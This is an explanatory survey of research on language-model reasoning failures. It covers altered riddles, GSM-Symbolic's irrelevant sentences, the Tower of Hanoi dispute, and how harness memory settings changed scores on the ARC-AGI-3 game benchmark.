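The resemblance could also lead a model to treat the altered word as a typing error and answer the famous riddle, as if the person had meant to type that. Disguising the riddle would prevent this too, because the altered word would no longer look like a mistake, so the improvement is compatible with both explanations.

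Yan and colleagues tested the second explanation, that models take the changes for typing errors, by telling them that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal wording. The average score on the altered problems was 52 points below the original level without this warning and 47 points below with it. If the models followed the warning, assumed typing errors explain only about a tenth of the drop. But a model that ignores a changed word might also ignore the warning. Even so, some of the changes, such as "permanently infertile", are hard to mistake for typing errors.

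The third explanation is that the model reads the wording correctly but guesses why the person is asking. People don't normally ask how someone could arrive on Friday and leave on Monday, so a model might conclude that the person wants the riddle's clever answer. Models playing the trading game Farmers similarly added a rule that common sense suggested. Such guesses are often right in ordinary conversation, which may be why models make them.

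These explanations predict different results on new tests. If a model is retrieving a stored solution, it should do well on newly written riddle-style questions, which have no famous answer to retrieve. If it is guessing at the question's purpose, it should look for tricks there too, but less often when the question ends with "What day did he leave?" instead of "How is that possible?" If it is correcting what it takes to be a typo, it should be able to point out the change when asked, and a small change should mislead it more often than a long, explicit one.

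*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Some of the models' answers contradicted the altered clues, so the models can't have derived those answers from the clues. They might have memorised the published answer or filled in a familiar pattern from widely used languages. The paper proposes testing models on reworded puzzles and new puzzles in extinct languages, and tracing which parts of the input influenced an answer.

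### Luchins's water jars

People also keep using a method after it has stopped being the right one. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed this in experiments with imaginary water jars, which he published in 1942. In one problem the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the smallest jar twice:

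127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems with the same solution, people had to measure 20 units using jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The old method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most people who had practised the long method used it again, while people without that practice usually found the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old method gives 42 and only 28 − 3 works. Many people in the practised group failed to solve this problem.

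Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) applies the idea to language models, using puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Players sort words into groups, and some words seem to fit more than one group.

The altered riddles are most like the last jar problem, because the familiar method gives a wrong answer. Luchins's participants could obviously subtract 3 from 28, so their failure didn't mean that they lacked the skill. Models do better on disguised puzzles, which suggests that many of their failures don't reflect a lack of skill either. But Luchins's participants picked up their habit in a few minutes from a run of similar problems, which they could reasonably expect to continue, whereas a model gets a riddle on its own and its habit comes from training. To compare the two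 more closely, an experimenter could teach people the original riddles until they knew them by heart, then give them the altered ones.

### Warnings and restatement

Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" as a warning before the problems that had a shorter solution. This helped some of them, but others kept using the long method.

Warnings have had a similarly partial effect on language models. The one that Yan and colleagues used raised o1's score on the altered problems from 29.9% to 41.0%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 22.7% to 26.3%. It also lowered scores on the original problems by 3 points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's fell from 81.9% to 44.4%. Some models took the wording too strictly after the warning, for instance by refusing to decide whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness. Showing the models an example of an altered problem also helped only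 slightly.

Jang and colleagues tried three hints on Qwen3-32B, one for each pattern of error. Depending on the hint, its score rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7% on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5% on the altered MATH500 problems. Changes in its scores on the original problems were within the margins of error. Even with the best hint, Qwen3-32B got more than half of the altered problems wrong.

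Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told five open models not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. The models' scores on the altered puzzles rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points, with the best model's score rising from 49.7% to 56.4%.

Another possible remedy is to have the model restate the problem before solving it, so that it has to write down the changed condition. Jang and colleagues propose an automatic version of this but report no results for it. The closest evidence comes from Malek and colleagues' disguised puzzles, which in effect restate a problem in an unfamiliar setting. They raised scores by 5 to 19 points. But o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote those versions, and the researchers then checked them and edited some. A model that restates a riddle without such a check could put the famous trick back in.

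## Do scores hold when a problem's wording, setting or size changes?

An altered riddle has a different answer from the famous one, so a model that repeats the answer it remembers will get it wrong. Researchers have also tried milder changes that leave the method the same, such as putting new numbers into a word problem, moving it to an unreal setting or adding pieces to a puzzle. A solver who knows the method should do about as well as before, apart from slips when the solution takes more steps.

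### Alice's brother

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. Each brother has seven sisters, because Alice is also his sister. A brother always has one more sister than Alice does, however many brothers there are.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked language models how many sisters Alice's brother has in four versions of this family:

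| Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

In 60 attempts at each version, GPT-4 was almost always right about the last family and almost never right about the third. Averaged over the four versions and several prompts, GPT-4 scored 48%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4o 59%. Most other models of that generation scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

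The swings are stranger than a low average, which might only mean that the problem is harder for a model than it looks, because all four versions need the same single addition. The temperature setting may exaggerate the swings, though. A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest one. Nezhurina and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which in effect raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results. If an answer depended on a choice between two words, a model that gave the right one a 60% probability would choose it 98% of the time, while a model that gave it 40% would choose it 2% of the time. The researchers report that other settings gave the same main pattern, so the swings are probably real, but scores so close to 0 and 100% may overstate how much the model's probabilities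 differ between versions.

The researchers also tested the parts of the problem separately. They kept the same family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer as the original question. The models did well on all three, and the swings in their scores mostly disappeared, so trouble with family words or addition can't explain the failures. However, none of these questions requires a model both to take a sibling's point of view and to count Alice. The models may have struggled to combine the two, with the particular numbers affecting whether they succeeded.

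### From Alice's family to her friends

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, answered all four versions almost perfectly. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did much worse on a new version in which Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination, because the original problem was already public and the new version wasn't. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from almost zero to nearly perfect on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the one with both Alice and Bob. This shows that contamination can produce such a pattern, but not that it did so in Claude's case. The problem had been public for only about a month when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which left little time for it to enter the training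 data.

For reasoning models, the researchers used a disguised version about male and female friends, all of whom are friends with each other. Here are some of the average scores, next to the same models' scores on MATH-500, the collection of much harder mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues altered:

| Model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
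| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Reasoning models clearly did better than the others. Across the friends problem and two harder relatives of it, even very large models without long reasoning averaged well below 20%. But the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and most of the other reasoning models still swung strongly when the numbers in a problem changed. The swings were much smaller for o1-preview. Nezhurina and colleagues are inconsistent about o3-mini. They list it among the models with strong swings in their introduction, but describe its swings as weak in their results, with an average above 70%.

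The newest commercial model in the study was o3-mini, from January 2025, so the study can't show whether the models of 2026 still have this problem. The researchers' claim has become more modest since they first described the problem in *Alice in Wonderland* (2024). That paper's title used the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown". The 2026 title refers to generalization deficits, which better describes a model that gets more than half of the answers right.

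### New numbers in school problems

Apple researchers did something similar with a whole benchmark. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems, and turned each one into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Software filled in the blanks 50 times, which gave 50 new sets of 100 questions. The researchers also made longer versions with two extra conditions, such as a second price cut and a discount on a phone bill, and versions with an added sentence that makes no difference to the answer. These are the results for five of the 25 models:

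| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The drop in scores when names and numbers change is weak evidence for this. It is tiny or absent for some of the stronger models, and critics have questioned whether it is statistically significant even for the weaker ones.

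Phi-3.5-mini, for example, fell by 5.9 points. Its average over the 50 new sets is very precise, with a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the drop looks enormous if one treats the original 88% as exact, as Mirzadeh and colleagues did. But that 88% comes from only 100 questions, so its own standard error is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The drop is then only about 1.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised this kind of objection in 2025. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues stand by their own test but concede that their results aren't significant under the critics' assumptions.

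Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical new set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have slightly easier numbers, nearly all of the models would score slightly lower on the new ones. The new versions do have somewhat more three-digit answers, although the researchers found that modern models handle arithmetic of that size well. They also suggest contamination as a possible explanation.

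### Five small kiwis

The drops caused by irrelevant sentences are much too large for this objection to matter. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

School problems rarely include unneeded facts, so a model may have learned to use every number. It may also guess at why the small kiwis were mentioned, much as it may guess that an altered riddle still has a clever answer. Some of the added sentences can seem relevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but one could reasonably compare the cost of what is left after the donation, as two of the models did. Other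 mistakes are harder to excuse. When a question gave today's prices and added that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off today's bill and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

Solved examples didn't reliably help models ignore an irrelevant sentence. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant sentence, then asked a version that included it. Some weaker models improved a lot, but others barely changed.

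GSM-Symbolic is now mainly of historical interest. The newest model it tested is o1-preview, from September 2024, so the study's scores don't show how a 2026 model would handle the problem about Oliver's kiwis. There is little reason to repeat the version with new numbers, since GPT-4o already scored about 95% on it. Nezhurina and colleagues also see no conclusive evidence in GSM-Symbolic that strong models fail on simple problems.

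### A shootout for ice cream

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) changes the setting of a problem instead of its numbers. The model reads a commentary on a football shootout, in which two teams take five shots each, and says who won. In the unreal versions, a hit earns ice cream or a car instead of a point, or the teams shoot a net at a ball. Other versions reverse part of the scoring, so that only misses earn points or the lowest score wins. All of these versions require the same counting.

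They tested 14 models, with 100 games for each version. The second column of scores comes from a separate test in which the prompt began with three solved examples.

| Version | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shootout | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| Hits earn ice cream | 97.1% | 84.4% |
| Hits earn cars | 96.3% | 84.2% |
| Teams shoot a net at a ball | 96.1% | 83.0% |
| Lowest score wins | 95.2% | 82.9% |
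| Misses earn points | 90.7% | 77.8% |
| Misses earn points, and teams shoot a net at a ball | 90.3% | 75.7% |

The unreal settings made almost no difference to the average score. Awarding points for misses did, but a model that kept to the ordinary rule would have got only the draws right, about a quarter of the games, so most models were following the new rule most of the time. A few scores fell much further than the average. Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses earned points. GPT-4.1 mini had no trouble with that change but fell from 100% to 78% when the lowest score won.

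Two of the 14 were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama Nemotron Ultra, and both scored 100% in all seven versions when the prompt contained no examples. This is good evidence that absurdity alone doesn't lower their scores, at least when the task is no harder than counting to five.

The drop with examples is puzzling, because examples usually help. Part of the drop occurred because Albright and colleagues drew both the examples and the final question from the half of the games that models had found hardest. That choice could at most have doubled the error rate, even if every earlier mistake had been in that half, but in the ordinary shootout the rate rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. The choice explains even less for the reasoning models, which had made no earlier mistakes. With examples, they scored 99% on average in the ordinary game and 91% when misses earned points. The examples may have disrupted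 their use of the unusual rule, though the researchers only guess at the cause.

### Bigger puzzles

The best-known test of size is also from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player has to move a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disc at a time and can't put a larger disc on a smaller one.

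Moving n discs requires moving the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc, and then the other n − 1 onto it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In the river crossing puzzle, pairs made up of an actor and their agent must cross a river in a small boat, which can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for more.

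"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, models without long reasoning did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds scored close to zero on large puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude solved five-disc puzzles almost perfectly, but the models began to fail at around eight discs. In river crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve, and it typically broke a rule within the first few moves.

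As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to generate less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Including the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models don't develop problem-solving abilities that carry over to larger cases.

### Why six pairs can't cross

Some of the failures in river crossing were unavoidable, because a boat that holds three people can't get more than five pairs across. Suppose six pairs start on the left bank. An actor can be with agents only if their own agent is there too, so whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must contain only complete pairs.

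The boat can take at most three agents from the left bank at the start of this stage, so at most three pairs are on the right. Somebody has to bring the boat back. A single person would leave a partner behind, and three people can't form complete pairs, so exactly one pair returns and at most two remain. All the agents on the right could go back instead, but then this stage has to begin again. The next trip can also take only one pair, so the number of pairs on the right goes from two to three and back to two.

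The players can escape this cycle only by taking all the remaining agents off the left bank in one trip. The boat holds three, so this works with five pairs, when two pairs are on the right and three are on the left. With six pairs, at least four agents are always on the left when the boat is there, so at least one has to stay behind.

Shojaee and colleagues still tested six or more pairs with this boat and counted the results as failures. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and his objection invalidates the results for those sizes. It doesn't affect Claude's failure with three pairs, who can cross in a two-person boat.

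### The arithmetic of long answers

Lawsen also objected to how the researchers graded the Tower of Hanoi, where one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong. Even very rare errors add up over an answer this long. If they are independent and the accuracy per step is 99.99%, the chance of completing 10,000 steps perfectly is

0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

so a model that makes one mistake in 10,000 steps would still fail almost two thirds of the time. In Lawsen's example a step is a token, and a move takes about ten tokens, so 10,000 tokens is roughly the length of a ten-disc solution. This is what different accuracies per move would mean for the puzzle:

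| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

But length alone doesn't seem to be enough to explain the collapse. A model that solved the five-disc puzzle 95% of the time would get about 99.83% of moves right, and at that rate it should solve the eight-disc puzzle about 66% of the time. When Shojaee and colleagues examined the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning, almost none were correct with eight discs or more. Claude also made its first mistake within 50 moves with 12 discs, but only after more than 100 moves with ten. Its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew, unless it was giving up for some other reason.

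### Did the models just stop writing?

Lawsen argues that models stop because the answer is too long. As evidence, he cites a social media user's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. An earlier draft of his comment assumed that models wrote out the whole list of moves again at each step, so that a limit of 64,000 tokens would allow only six or seven discs, close to where the models failed. Commenters pointed out that the models don't repeat the list. With the calculation corrected, the limit allows 12 or 13 discs, so it can't explain failures at eight or nine. Lawsen now argues that the models stop well before the limit forces them to.

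He also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. He reports very high accuracy but acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, so a model could reproduce one from its training data. The test still suggests that the models have learned the method. But Shojaee and colleagues had found that models failed even when the prompt included the method, so the dispute is about whether they can carry it out.

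Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with writing most of the comment, but that doesn't make its arguments wrong, and anyone can check the one about river crossing. The rest are reasonable suggestions with little data behind them, and the comment doesn't refute the whole Apple study.

### The corrected replication

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position Gemini had last reached. No single answer was long, but Gemini still failed consistently with about eight discs or more. It also generated fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too large for it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models fail only because they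 avoid long answers.

Splitting up the task didn't stop the risk of failure from building up, though, because every request still had to succeed. Letting two copies of Gemini take turns made the results worse. They struggled with as few as four discs, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

Results on river crossing were very different when the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little difficulty when the boat held two people, which is enough to get at most three pairs across. When the boat held four, it reliably got 100 pairs across. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

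Gemini's success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because the boat had four seats. Two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, so each round trip moves one more pair to the other side. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but the solver has nothing new to work out after the first few. With five pairs and three seats, the solver has to reach exactly the right position to escape the cycle described above, so size is a poor measure of difficulty in this puzzle. Gemini did repeat a simple procedure for almost 200 moves, so the length of the answer alone can't explain its failure with the 255 moves of an eight-disc tower. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi don't repeat so simply, and the position is easier to lose track of.

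Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only Gemini, so their replication doesn't show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have done on the corrected puzzles. Some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

### Which drops survive?

The best-supported drops in word problems are the swings in scores on the Alice problem and the errors models make when a problem includes irrelevant sentences. Both are far too large to be chance, and control questions rule out the simplest alternative explanations for the Alice results. The small losses with new numbers in GSM-Symbolic are not well established, and unreal settings made almost no difference in Absurd World.

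The failures on river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have to be excluded. The collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still stands, since Gemini failed at about the same size even when it had to write only a few moves at a time. But it is better evidence that 2025 models couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure than that they lacked the method.

The surviving drops in score all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) concludes that models still fail even in seemingly simple cases, but it appeared in January 2026, so it can't show whether models released since then do too.

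## Can AI systems work out a game when nobody tells them the rules?

In nearly all the tests of language models so far, the prompt stated the rules or used a game the model already knew. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that are new to the model and come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best model at launch scored 0.5%, and by November the best score was 100%. Much of the argument about this rise concerns the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and keeps its notes.

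### Working out cd82

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Language models receive the grid as text. Depending on the game, the player has up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

The designers tried to leave out anything a player could have learned from other games or from their culture. The games have no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and green never means "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, bounce off each other or pursue goals. Dubey and colleagues had found that people rely heavily on familiar pictures in a new game, so leaving them out removes much of people's usual advantage.

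One of the 25 public games is code-named cd82, since a real name might give away the goal. It has a container, some paint and a target pattern in the top left corner. A player might begin by pressing every key and find that the third turns the container and the fifth applies paint. To win, the player also has to guess that the pattern should be copied and that the container's angle affects where the paint ends up. The player can then turn the container, dip it and compare the result with the pattern. A wrong guess should show up quickly, because the result won't match.

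The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. Later levels require players to combine what they have learned, so a player who won the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

### Ten people per game

The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and the testers asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two of the ten people completed every level.

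The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person could solve them all. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

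### Counting moves

A program can complete many of these levels without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program, built for a 2025 preview of the benchmark, that mapped the screens it had reached and explored systematically from there. Without any training, it completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six games and did much better than agents based on language models.

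The official score penalises this kind of search by counting moves. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of moves they made and takes roughly the middle person as the baseline. If that person needed h moves and the AI system needs a moves, then

level score = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and the official test stops it once it has used five times as many. Reasoning doesn't count as a move, so a model can think for as long as it likes.

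Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, which makes 15 in total. A system that completed three levels at the human pace and then got stuck would score

(1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%

and at half that pace it would score only 10%. The overall score is the average over all games. For official scores, the foundation uses 55 semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' models during the test. It keeps another 55 for its own competition.

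An overall score of 0.5% is very low even by this strict measure. If every game had five levels, a model could get that score by completing only the first level of one game out of 13 at the human pace.

### "Almost certain failure"

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that when a language model faces a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure" (quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*).

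Some of their evidence concerns other kinds of program. Programs that learn by reinforcement learning can break down after small changes, as the Atari programs did, and need far more practice than people, as Dubey and colleagues found. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide.

The researchers argue that language models' successes often depend on elaborate software built for one game, and that the models do much worse without it. NYU Tandon reports that they trace this to the training data, which consists of text rather than sequences of moves and their results. Togelius, who had also tried language models on an updated version of an older game benchmark, says in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them."

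The researchers propose a much harder test than ARC-AGI-3. An AI system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam (an online shop for computer games) or Apple's App Store, with no more practice than a person would need. They write that nobody is close to achieving this or even seriously trying.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The first ARC-AGI-3 results fitted their argument well. These are official scores on the semi-private games, using what the foundation now calls its Standard harness:

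| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

When the foundation tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It didn't retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Some of the improvement since the launch may come from the new prompt, though Opus 4.8 gained only about a point with it.

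The models also used different levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testers had time to run Opus 5 only at high effort. Astra scored 54.8% at its own high setting, though the two companies' settings may not be equivalent.

### Three kinds of early failure

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and the models' reasoning. AI coding tools compared the reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

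Most often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it to win. By its fourth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified that the third key turned the container, and by its sixth, that the fifth key applied paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or as Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour, and it mistook another game for Breakout. This resembles the mistake models made with the altered riddles, except that a visual likeness triggered it instead of famous wording.

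In other cases, a model completed a level despite misunderstanding the rules. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 wrongly inferred that a click teleported the character it was controlling, but the first level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 moves. The second level required it to match shapes and push them. Opus then wrongly inferred that clicking on a target would fill it, and it never recovered. Counting only completed levels would have given the false impression that Opus understood the first one.

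Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 produced good ideas but didn't stick to them. In a game called ar25, where movements are mirrored, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is less direct because the official test didn't return its reasoning, so the foundation had to run it again in a mode that prompted it for more explanation.

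### What the harness discards

A language model retains nothing between requests, so before every move the harness has to send it the current grid and whatever the harness has kept from earlier moves. A reasoning model then writes private reasoning, followed by a reply that contains the move and perhaps a short note. The official harness kept the replies and discarded the private reasoning.

Suppose a model playing cd82 reasons that it must turn the container twice before dipping it, then replies with only the first key press. On its next move, it can see which key it pressed but not why, so it has to work out the plan again. GPT-5.5 kept starting over with new theories, which is roughly what one would expect if it couldn't see its earlier reasoning. Some of the failures in the replays may therefore be due to the missing reasoning rather than the model's ability.

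The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model's input could hold at most the 42 most recent grids.

Bigio and Sanders changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their harness kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old messages when the conversation gets too long. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it generated about a sixth as many tokens. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

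OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result. The 38.3% also can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.16%, which came from the harder semi-private games. But the same model played the same games under both conditions, so the increase is good evidence that the official harness had hidden much of its ability. Even with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the estimated 48% for the average person, so poor memory wasn't its only problem.

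The foundation then added a second official option, the Provider Adapter harness, which lets each model use the memory features its developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models these are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores on the semi-private games with both:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
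| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra may have scored higher because the harness retained its reasoning, so it no longer had to work out each game from scratch on every move. But that may not explain the first row, where its score rose by more than 60 points with effort set to "none". If Astra does no private reasoning at that setting, the harness has nothing to retain. Compaction, or something else about how the harness handles the conversation, may matter more. The foundation reports no separate tests of retained reasoning and compaction.

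Another odd result is that Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. Perhaps it wrote more of its thinking in its replies when it couldn't reason privately, and the harness kept those replies. This is only a guess, but it would fit OpenAI's complaint.

### Is a common harness fair?

The foundation argues that the Standard harness treats every model alike, so differences in score reflect the models rather than their developers' software or the ingenuity of whoever built the harness. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without special software and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. A harness can evidently make a model look very capable at games the harness suits.

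OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings, and that these settings are the ones people use in ChatGPT. This is a fair point. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about games, so the Duke example is not an objection to them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports another dispute, over whether the foundation connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Claude's had. If it did, the conditions were less equal than they seemed.

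Rival developers can't use OpenAI's own memory features, but the foundation presents the Provider Adapter harness as a way to test any model with its own developer's features. It says it will report both kinds of score from now on. Some accounts, however, attribute the 99.9% to special help, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the harness as inaccessible to rival developers.

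The Standard harness still puts a model at a greater disadvantage if it thinks at length in private and replies briefly, so it partly tests how well a model writes notes for itself. That skill is useful, so the score is worth continuing to report. But the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the Provider Adapter score is the better comparison for judging whether a system can work out a game as people do.

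### Astra's shorthand

Astra's notes from the games were unusually compact. In a game called s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Another note listed each control's coordinates and what it did. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

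These notes connect the effect of each control to a plan, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. Opus 5 wrote this way before Astra did. According to The Decoder, it had already translated games into algebraic notation in July, including equations for reflections. The notes don't prove that the models used them to choose moves, and in atomic chess models sometimes rejected a move in writing and then played it. Researchers could test this by changing a rule in the notes between moves and checking whether the model's play changes to match.

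In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no such help.

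With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, and without those tools, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even once it could complete the games. The comparison slightly favors Astra, because the testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they completed regardless of how many moves they used, so they had little reason to save moves. Astra also cost far more, at about $315 per game at this setting, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

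### Results since September

Astra's score is no longer exceptional. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts scores from either harness, so these figures may not be comparable with the earlier rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

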